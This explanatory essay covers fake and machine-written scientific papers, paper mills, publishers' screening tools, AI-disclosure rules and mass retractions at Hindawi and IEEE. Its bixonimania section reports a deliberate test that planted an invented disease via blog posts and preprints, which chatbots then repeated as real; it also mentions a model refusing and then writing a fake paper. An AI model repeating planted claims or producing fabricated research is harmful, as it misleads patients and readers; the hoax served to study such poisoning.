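We can't estimate from the study how common such papers are in Google Scholar. An author who reads a draft even once will usually delete "as of my last knowledge update", so the search finds only papers by the most careless authors. Haider and colleagues call the papers "GPT-fabricated", but a leftover phrase is evidence of how the text was written, not of whether the research was made up.

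Later counts measured different things, so they can't be combined with the 139 to calculate a trend. NBC News counted papers in one network of fake journals, and Brzozowski and Chung counted records for two journal titles. These counts do show that a single operation can now produce more fakes than Haider and colleagues found in all of Google Scholar.

Some people post fake papers mainly for the reference lists. The Scientist reports that a group of researchers including O'Brien, Liebel and Baltes found reworded copies of real articles on several preprint servers, under the names of authors who don't exist. The references seemed designed to raise certain people's citation counts. Labbé had used SCIgen to raise Ike Antkare's citation count in the same way in 2010. *AI-generated Papers and Manipulation of Academic Metrics* (2025), a case study from Royal Holloway, University of London, also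 covers machine-written papers and inflated metrics.

### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how false information gets into chatbots. Early in 2024 she and her colleagues invented bixonimania, a disease that supposedly makes the eyelids pink and sore after too much screen time. They published two blog posts and two preprints about it. Because they meant to reveal the deception, this was a hoax, but it targeted chatbots rather than a journal.

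The preprints contained many signs that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". Osmanovic Thunström explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and the methods section said the whole paper was made up. She had expected some kind of filter to keep the preprints out of chatbots' answers.

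By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some of these answers were to questions that already used the word "bixonimania", which made a wrong answer more likely. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, a chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It mentioned bixonimania after she had ruled those out and said she spent a lot of time at a screen.

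Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax to follow information from the web into a model's training data, but the chatbots may have found it another way. Developers usually need months to turn newly collected text into a finished model, and the first answers came within weeks or a few months. Copilot could search the web while answering, so it may have found the blog posts that way. The difference affects how the mistake can be corrected, because a search tool can stop repeating a page once the page is removed, while a trained model may keep what it learned until its developer replaces the model.

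People also treated the disease as real. Three researchers at a medical institute in India cited the preprints as genuine in a paper that described bixonimania as an emerging condition, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. The paper appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. The researchers almost certainly hadn't read the preprints, and the referees evidently hadn't looked them up. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made chatbots more confident that the disease was real. That is plausible because a peer-reviewed article looks more reliable than a blog, but testing it would require comparing chatbots' answers from before and after the citation.

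The preprint server later took down both papers, and *Cureus* retracted the article that cited them. According to the newsletter aicentral, the retraction followed questions from *Nature*, not a check by the journal. A reference checker would probably have approved the citation before then because the preprints existed, even though the disease, the patients, the author and the author's university were made up.

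In May 2026 a widely shared thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. The number was OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives in a day. The hoax showed that several chatbots repeated an invented disease and that at least one journal printed it, but not how many patients saw the name or that anyone got the wrong treatment because of it.

### Planting papers for political ends

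Haider and colleagues fear that somebody could plant fake papers to mislead the public on a disputed subject, which they call "evidence hacking". They point out that 57% of their suspect papers were about health, the environment or computing, where governments rely on research. But these fields are so large that a large share of all papers would fall into them anyway, and we can't tell whether 57% is high without knowing the share among ordinary papers in Google Scholar. Haider and colleagues also don't claim to have found a campaign. A paper with a chatbot's apology left in the text looks more like the work of a hurried author than of someone trying to mislead the public.

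Osmanovic Thunström has a similar worry, and her hoax is better evidence that planting false claims could work. Four short documents were enough to get one into several chatbots. However, nobody else had written about bixonimania, so a search for the word could find only the hoax. Someone planting a false claim about vaccines would have to compete with thousands of real studies, and would probably need far more papers or much better ones. The Zenodo uploads suggest that producing a thousand papers is no longer difficult, but it might be hard to get search engines and chatbots to favor them over genuine research.

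An invented expert has already appeared in a political rumour. After US Border Patrol agents killed Alex Pretti in January 2026, Facebook posts falsely claimed that he had lost his nursing job for misconduct. The fact-checking site Snopes found that the posts attributed the statement to an executive director named Dr. Elena Vasquez. The rumour's writer cited no paper, apparently thinking a name and a title would be convincing enough.

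## What publishers do before and after publication

Publishers can check manuscripts submitted to their own journals, but they can do little about fake articles on other websites. More than 50 publishers now share some of the checking through the Integrity Hub, an online service launched in 2022 by STM, a trade association of academic publishers. Together they screen about 200,000 papers a month with 20 tools that each look for a different pattern, according to STM (2026).

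### What the screening tools compare

Some tools compare a manuscript with known fakes. According to STM, the Papermill Alarm, from the company Clear Skies, rates a paper red if it closely resembles the products of known paper mills, orange if the resemblance is moderate and green if there is none. The tool may give a red rating to an honest paper that happens to follow the same template, or a green one to a paper from a mill that has changed its template.

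Other tools compare manuscripts with one another. A mill seeking quick acceptance may send the same paper to several journals at once, which most publishers forbid, but each publisher sees only its own copy. In October 2023 STM began a pilot to find these duplicates across publishers. IEEE, IOP Publishing and Taylor & Francis were among the first to join, according to Library Learning Space's *Pilot program will detect duplicate submissions that may indicate paper mill activity* (2023). The first version compared only details such as titles and abstracts, so a mill could have evaded it by rewriting a few sentences. Elsevier later supplied software that compares the full text, as *A community driven boost for research integrity* describes. With a little more work, a mill could use a language model to rewrite the full text too.

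Contact details can also reveal a paper mill. *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges*, by Abalkina and Kleiner, examines Tanu.pro, one of Europe's largest mills, which creates a new email address for each submission. The country in the address often differs from the country of the author's university. Dozens of papers with this kind of mismatch are much harder to explain than one, which might only mean that a researcher has moved abroad.

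According to ISSN's *STM Solutions launches paper mill detection tool* (2023), the Hub alerts the publisher's editors and research-integrity staff, who investigate and decide what to do. The Hub itself doesn't reject anything. COPE recommends that an editor take part in every decision to accept or reject a paper, rather than leaving it to software alone.

Publishers using the Hub stop about 1,000 submissions a month on suspicion of paper-mill activity, or 0.5% of those they screen. An earlier STM page also reported about 1,000 a month, when publishers were screening 125,000, or 0.8%. The share may have fallen because newer members receive fewer mill papers or because mills have learned to avoid the tools, though both totals are rounded. STM doesn't report how many of the 1,000 were honest papers or how many mill papers got through, so neither percentage measures how well the Hub works.

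### Two machine-written papers at *IEEE Access*

The journalist Benjamin Skuse tested some of these checks in October 2026 for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Skuse chose a familiar subject, optical solitons, which are pulses or beams of light that keep their shape as they travel. Free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini wrote the paper piece by piece, including the figures and references, about research that nobody had done. Skuse then submitted it to *IEEE Access*, a large open-access journal. Its executive editor, Jenny Mahoney, had agreed to the test beforehand, so the submission was neither a hoax nor a sting.

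Checks of its references exposed the invented study. The Integrity Hub marked 12 references as fabricated, and a separate tool from Molecular Connections couldn't verify 24, according to *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題* (林, 2026). Skuse also showed the paper to Gaetano Assanto, a soliton researcher in Rome and a former collaborator. Assanto thought the format looked professional, but he found too many abbreviations in the abstract and doubted some of the physics.

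For the second paper, Skuse gave a similar topic to FARS, the automated research system whose papers Oh and colleagues used to test slop detection. FARS proposed a study, ran the computations and wrote up the results. Skuse put his own name on the paper and deleted the sentence disclosing that an automated system had produced it.

Mahoney found no invented references in the FARS paper. She objected that it relied heavily on preprints, which no referee had reviewed, and told Skuse the journal would reject it for that reason. She also noticed that the figures had meaningless labels and other oddities, which the integrity tools had missed. The journal did not send either paper to referees or publish it.

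A reference checker works well against an author who invents a study and never looks at the bibliography, but it had nothing to find in the FARS paper. Some journals can reasonably reject a paper for citing too many preprints, but many honest researchers cite a lot of them, especially in fast-moving fields such as machine learning. Nobody has independently checked the FARS results, and the test gives no reason to think they are false. Mahoney knew that both papers were machine-generated, so she probably examined the figures more carefully than usual. Skuse's test would have been more informative if he had mixed the two papers with real submissions and not told the editor which were which.

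### A classifier for cancer papers

Publishers also want to know how many mill papers they have already published. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained BERT, a small language model already trained on general text, to recognise such papers from their titles and abstracts. They taught it to distinguish 2,202 papers that journals had retracted as paper-mill products from genuine cancer research.

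The classifier was 91% accurate in testing. It then flagged 261,245 of the 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, or 9.87%, according to the abstract on cancer.fr. The flagged share grew greatly over the period, including in the top 10% of journals by impact factor. More than 170,000 of the flagged papers had authors at Chinese institutions, making up 36% of all cancer papers from those institutions.

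An accuracy of 91% could mean very different things for those 261,245 papers. If half the papers in the test came from mills, a classifier with that accuracy might flag genuine papers as often as it misses mill papers, or it might rarely flag genuine papers but miss more mill papers. The table shows what the flags would mean in three such cases.

| Genuine papers wrongly flagged | Mill papers caught | Genuine papers among the 261,245 flags | Implied share of mill papers in the literature |
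|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 91% | about 236,000 (90%) | 1.1% |
| 4% | 86% | about 98,000 (38%) | 7.2% |
| 1% | 83% | about 24,000 (9%) | 10.8% |

AcademicJobs' *Machine Learning Detects 260,000+ Paper Mill Publications in Cancer Research* lists a low rate of false positives among the classifier's strengths, so the first row probably overstates how many genuine papers would be wrongly flagged. But even in the second row, the number is about 98,000.

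The classifier was trained on papers from mills that had already been caught, so it may also miss mills that write differently. It may confuse a mill's style with that of an overworked hospital doctor, since both might study one gene in one kind of tumour and describe it in the same stock phrases. According to SciTechDaily, Scancar and colleagues stress that the flags do not confirm fraud and that specialists should check them. The title and abstract contain no raw data or original images, so a specialist would have to ask the authors for those. Three journals are already piloting the tool on submissions, where a mistaken flag does less harm because the editor can ask for the data before publication.

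### Rules on AI

Publishers mostly agree that a language model can't be an author, because it can't take responsibility for a paper or answer questions about it. They also agree that authors should disclose how they used one, but they differ over where and how much. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks for disclosure in both the cover letter and the paper. The two largest commercial publishers, Elsevier and Springer Nature, exempt some language corrections. The rule at *IEEE Access* is stricter about such corrections (林).

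| Body | Where authors disclose | Correcting the language |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Cover letter, and acknowledgements or methods | Counts as writing assistance |
| COPE | Methods section or similar | No separate rule |
| Elsevier | A separate statement in the paper | Exempt for basic spelling and grammar |
| Springer Nature | Methods section or similar | Exempt for copy-editing |
| *IEEE Access* | Acknowledgements, naming the system and the passages | Disclosure recommended |

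An author who had ChatGPT correct the grammar might therefore have to declare it at one journal and not at another. This makes it harder to tell how many authors break the rules, but the available evidence suggests that very few disclose any AI use. Only six of the 195 flagged *JAMA Network Open* articles included a disclosure. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI use, or about 0.1%. Some of the other authors presumably used no AI, or used it only in ways their journal exempted, but that can't explain most of the gap between use and disclosure if surveys are right that more than 70% of researchers get writing help from a model.

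Authors have little reason to disclose that they used a chatbot, because doing so may make a referee suspicious and failing to do so rarely has consequences. One exception was a 2023 paper in IOP's journal *Physica Scripta*. Cabanac noticed that it contained "Regenerate Response", the label of a button in ChatGPT. The authors admitted using the chatbot to help draft the paper, and the publisher retracted it because they had not declared this, according to Futurism's *Paper retracted authors used ChatGPT*.

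The ICLR conference bars purely AI-written papers from its main programme and requires authors to state how they used AI. Its workshop chair, Yanan Sui, admitted to Scientific American that journals and conferences usually have no reliable way to detect AI use. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) reports that in October 2025 arXiv's computer science section began requiring survey articles to pass peer review elsewhere before authors post them. ArXiv applied the same rule to position papers, which argue for a view. Both kinds of paper are easy to produce with a language model because they need no new results.

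ArXiv's rule applies to every survey, whether a person or a machine wrote it, so its moderators don't need a detector. The rule is unfair to researchers who write a good survey and have to wait a year for a journal to accept it. It also passes the work of checking to journals, many of which are short of referees too.

### Checking who the authors are

Hong's 20 impostors and the many works attributed to Elena Vasquez show why journals might want to check that their authors exist. In 2025 STM recommended that publishers ask authors, referees and guest editors for better proof of identity. A researcher could log in through a university's system, for instance, or use an institutional email address, and someone with neither could show an official document. ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a permanent number, can also record that an employer has confirmed a person's post. Without that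 confirmation an ORCID number proves little, because anyone can register for one.

These checks would have stopped most of Hong's submissions, which came from private addresses. They are less effective against someone with a real academic post. Diago's genuine university address, for example, would have passed despite the false name. A paper mill's customers usually don't hide their identity, since they need their own names on the paper to get a degree or a promotion.

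Identity checks can still make repeated fraud harder. A forger can rewrite a rejected paper in minutes, but someone who has had to prove who they are can't easily get a new employer and a new passport, so a publisher could refuse further papers from a known buyer. These checks demand more proof from independent researchers and those at universities without a suitable login system.

### How a journal retracts a paper

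COPE advises editors to consider retracting a published article if they have clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, whether because of fraud or an honest mistake. They should also consider it if the authors plagiarised the article or somebody manipulated the peer review. The editor normally first asks the authors for an explanation and the data. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the editor may ask the authors' employer to investigate, and can meanwhile publish an "expression of concern" to warn readers. The authors may object to a retraction, but they can't veto it.

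Sometimes someone other than the journal's own editor decides whether to retract a paper. *Ceramics International*, an Elsevier journal, retracted 56 papers between July and August 2026 for faults such as overlapping images and suspicious changes of authorship. An outside expert in the field had requested more than 50 of these retractions, according to Retraction Watch's *Ceramics journal pulls dozens of papers flagged for integrity concerns* (2026). An outsider is useful when the journal's editors might have to judge their own decisions or have too many papers to handle.

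Publishers often retract large batches of papers because peer review failed, which is easier to establish than fabrication. In 2022 Elsevier began retracting 500 papers from *Materials Today: Proceedings* because their review had fallen below its standards, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracting 500 papers for shoddy peer review* (2022). James Heathers, co-inventor of the GRIM test, had found at least 1,500 papers there that were off the journal's subject. Elsevier didn't need to prove that any result was false, so a reader of the notice doesn't learn whether the experiment took place, and an honest author gets the same notice as a fraudulent one.

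Hoaxes are usually quicker to deal with because the author confesses. *Gender, Place & Culture* could retract the dog-park paper because its author was invented, without investigating its data. A fraudster has good reason to deny the charge, and the journal may have to wait for a university to act, as *Anaesthesia* did for more than a year. However, a confession doesn't oblige a journal to do anything. *Social Text* never retracted Sokal's article, and anyone can still cite it. Leaving it unretracted is defensible because the article is now a famous historical document, though a reader who finds it through a search engine may not know it was a hoax.

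Other journals may also need to correct papers that cite a retracted article. In November 2024, *IEEE Access* issued about 40 corrections to remove retracted articles from papers' reference lists, according to Retraction Watch's *Engineering publisher pulled 57 papers in a day for peer review ‘irregularities’* (2024).

### Hindawi and IEEE

The largest clean-up so far was at Hindawi, an open-access publisher that the American company Wiley bought in 2021 for $298 million. Hindawi had expanded rapidly through special issues, which are themed collections put together by guest editors. Paper mills got their own people appointed as guest editors or referees, who then approved one another's papers. Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023, and the total had passed 11,000 by the following year. Wiley closed 19 of the journals and dropped the Hindawi name.

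Hindawi's standard retraction notice listed several possible faults, such as irrelevant citations, incoherent text and manipulated peer review, without specifying which applied to the article. Hindawi also stated that it had not investigated whether the authors knew about the manipulation. This approach allowed it to retract thousands of papers in a year. Most of the papers dated from before ChatGPT's release or soon after, so the paper mills had filled these journals without much help from modern language models.

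In October 2026, IEEE came under scrutiny over papers whose authorship had been advertised for sale. Ozturk, Anna Abalkina, Marie Kunešová and Solal Pirelli collected offers of authorship from more than 200 social media channels and matched the advertised titles, by software and by hand, with papers in IEEE's conference proceedings. The first version of their study, *Opening Pandora's box* (Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues, 2026), identified 1,720 papers. A later version matched 2,062 of 4,407 advertised titles. Such papers made up more than 20% of the total at three conferences, according to *数百条通过广告购买的论文最终刊发* (李, 2026).

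One Facebook advertisement offered fifth authorship of a paper on managing soil fertility for about $64, or first authorship for $87. Across the collection, first authorship cost between $43 and $400. The sellers made little effort to hide. *BuyTheBy* (2026), a separate project, collected 18,710 advertisements from seven businesses, one of which dealt almost entirely in IEEE proceedings and small regional journals. At some IEEE conferences, up to 73% of papers had exactly six authors. Abalkina suspects that IEEE's web pages show only a limited number of names, so nobody wants to pay to be seventh.

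IEEE had retracted only 66 of the 2,062 papers by August. In late October it retracted 1,417 at once, which research-integrity experts called the largest batch any academic publisher had retracted, according to *创纪录的撤稿* (王, 2026). That brought the total to 1,622, or 79% of the list. Abalkina found the speed of IEEE's response hard to believe.

IEEE was right to be cautious in its notices, which state that the papers "may have been sold". If somebody advertises a title and a paper with that title appears later, the seller almost certainly had access to the paper and probably sold some of the authorship places on it. The match doesn't show which authors paid or whether the research was real. But a false author list is enough reason to retract a paper, because readers no longer know who did the work or who can answer for it.

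Research Information's *IEEE retracts approximately 1,400 papers following integrity review* reports IEEE's point that the retracted papers were less than 0.06% of its conference papers over six years. This is a poor measure of how much of the literature the mills sold, because it counts only papers whose advertisements somebody saved, and many sellers delete their offers after a few weeks or months.

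### Delay, money and secrecy

Publishers attribute their slowness to the size of the job. IEEE publishes more than 350,000 conference papers a year, and local organisations run many of the conferences under contract. IEEE may inspect the conferences' peer review but usually does so only when something has gone wrong. IEEE's head of publishing ethics, Luigi Longobardi, wants universities and funders to help investigate the named authors, according to 李. This is reasonable because a publisher can't question people under oath or search their laboratories, and a wrongful retraction can ruin an honest career.

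But IEEE had known about the general problem for years. Kendra Albert, who taught law at Harvard, emailed IEEE in August 2022 to warn that problems at certain conferences were widespread enough to suggest "systemic issues with their peer review systems", according to Retraction Watch's *Plague of anomalies in conference proceedings hint at systemic issues* (2023). IEEE is still considering whether to use screening software on more of its conference submissions. Its retractions rose from 66 to 1,622 in about three months once the list was public and journalists were asking about it, which suggests that due process doesn't take four years.

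Other publishers have acted only after an outside body did. Clarivate, whose Web of Science index many universities use to judge journals, put Taylor & Francis's *Bioengineered* on hold in 2024 and delisted it in May 2025. The publisher stopped taking submissions in July 2025 and retracted another 119 papers in October 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues*, 2026). Elsevier's *Science of the Total Environment* retracted 165 papers in 2026, after Clarivate had delisted it in November 2025 (Retraction Watch, *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest*, 2026). This order of events suggests that authors and readers learned of the problems from Clarivate before they learned of them from the publishers, though it doesn't prove that delisting caused the retractions, because the publishers may already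 have been investigating.

Critics often blame the fees authors pay, which give an open-access publisher a reason to accept papers and not to investigate them later. Wiley lost about $9 million in revenue in a single quarter when it paused Hindawi's special issues, which supports the critics' view of the incentive but also shows that a publisher can act against it. Fees can't be the whole explanation, since subscription publishers sold SCIgen papers for years.

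A high rejection rate does not protect a journal either. Langari's *Journal of Intelligent & Fuzzy Systems* rejected 82.5% of its submissions, but its publisher, Sage, later retracted more than 1,500 of its papers. Sage had been investigating since early 2024 and retracted them in batches of 467, 416 and 678, according to Retraction Watch's *A new journal record*.

Publishers have good reason to keep some of their methods secret, because a mill that knows exactly what the Papermill Alarm checks for can test its papers before submitting them, just as it can check them against the public list of tortured phrases. But STM could report how many flagged papers turned out to be honest, and how many mill papers its tools missed in a blind test, without revealing what the tools check for. Until it does, neither an editor who rejects a paper after a red rating nor the paper's author can judge how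 reliable the rating is.

An estimated 400,000 published studies came from paper mills, and journals have retracted or corrected only 56,000, according to Abalkina and Kleiner. Even if the true total is half the estimate, most paper-mill studies are still in the literature without a warning.

### Whether cheap fakes must win

Many editors fear that they can't keep up. Submissions to the journal *Security Dialogue* have doubled in a year, its managing editor Marit Moe-Pryce said, and several editors now have to approach far more referees than before, according to AI Directory's *Scientists say AI made papers are flooding peer review*. Ma argues that writing a plausible paper used to take so much time and skill that the effort kept many bad papers out. Language models have removed most of that effort but haven't much reduced the work of checking. Since somebody has to check each paper separately,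 Ma concludes that unreliable ones will pile up faster than anyone can remove them.

Before language models, the effort of writing fake papers like those in the grievance-studies hoax deterred individuals, but it didn't deter paper mills, which spread the cost of one manuscript over several buyers. Hindawi's troubles began before ChatGPT existed, and SCIgen could already generate worthless papers for free in 2005. Unlike SCIgen, language models can produce papers that a specialist has to read with some care before rejecting them.

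Writing a fake paper now takes little effort. For *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (2026), a researcher at the University of Virginia set out to produce, with little effort, an absurd paper that looked legitimate. Claude Opus 4.6 refused a few times and then complied. Even so, many journals charge a fee, and a forger who uses a real name risks a retraction that employers can find.

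How much work checking still takes depends on what the journal checks. A program can look up 40 references or search for a duplicate manuscript in seconds. Judging whether the evidence supports the conclusions takes much longer, and Ma thinks this is most of the work. Ma cites tests in which programs missed many of the serious errors in manuscripts. Stronger models will probably do better, and referees already use AI, with or without permission. The detection company Pangram estimated that 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated, according to Slashdot. However, Gavi's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing* reports an experiment in which three of four models favoured well-known authors and all four favoured prominent institutions. A forger who uses a Stanford professor's name could benefit from both biases.

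Some checks are impossible for a journal however much it spends, such as finding out from the manuscript alone whether a study's patients existed.

The argument's conclusion that checking everything must exceed the available time doesn't follow if a quick check comes first. Suppose a journal receives 10,000 honest papers a year and its screen never stops one. Screening takes six minutes a paper, and full review takes ten hours.

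| Fakes submitted | Share the screen stops | Fakes sent to referees | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 200 | 103,100 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 2,000 | 122,000 |
| 100,000 | 80% | 20,000 | 311,000 |
| 100,000 | 99% | 1,000 | 121,000 |

An increase from 1,000 fakes to 10,000 adds less than a fifth to the referees' work. Another tenfold increase would overwhelm them unless the screen caught about 99% of fakes. A real screen would also stop some honest papers, and tightening it to catch more fakes usually stops more honest papers too. If it wrongly stopped 5% of them, 500 honest authors a year would be turned away. Journals may well keep up with the volume and still do harm by rejecting honest papers that look suspicious.

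Journals can also limit the number of papers instead of checking them faster. Computer science conferences have begun to impose caps, according to an October 2026 headline in Retraction Watch. Journals can also make authors do more of the work. Interviews like TMLR's are too slow for most journals, but an editor can easily request version histories or raw data. A forger has to invent these files, which an honest author already has, though a language model can help with that.

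Ma proposes that authors submit a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. Referees could then check one link at a time without reconstructing the argument from the prose. This would help with honest papers whose reasoning is hard to follow, and it might expose a conclusion that has no evidence. But a language model could also fill in a blueprint for an invented trial, linking each claim to a table of fabricated patient data.
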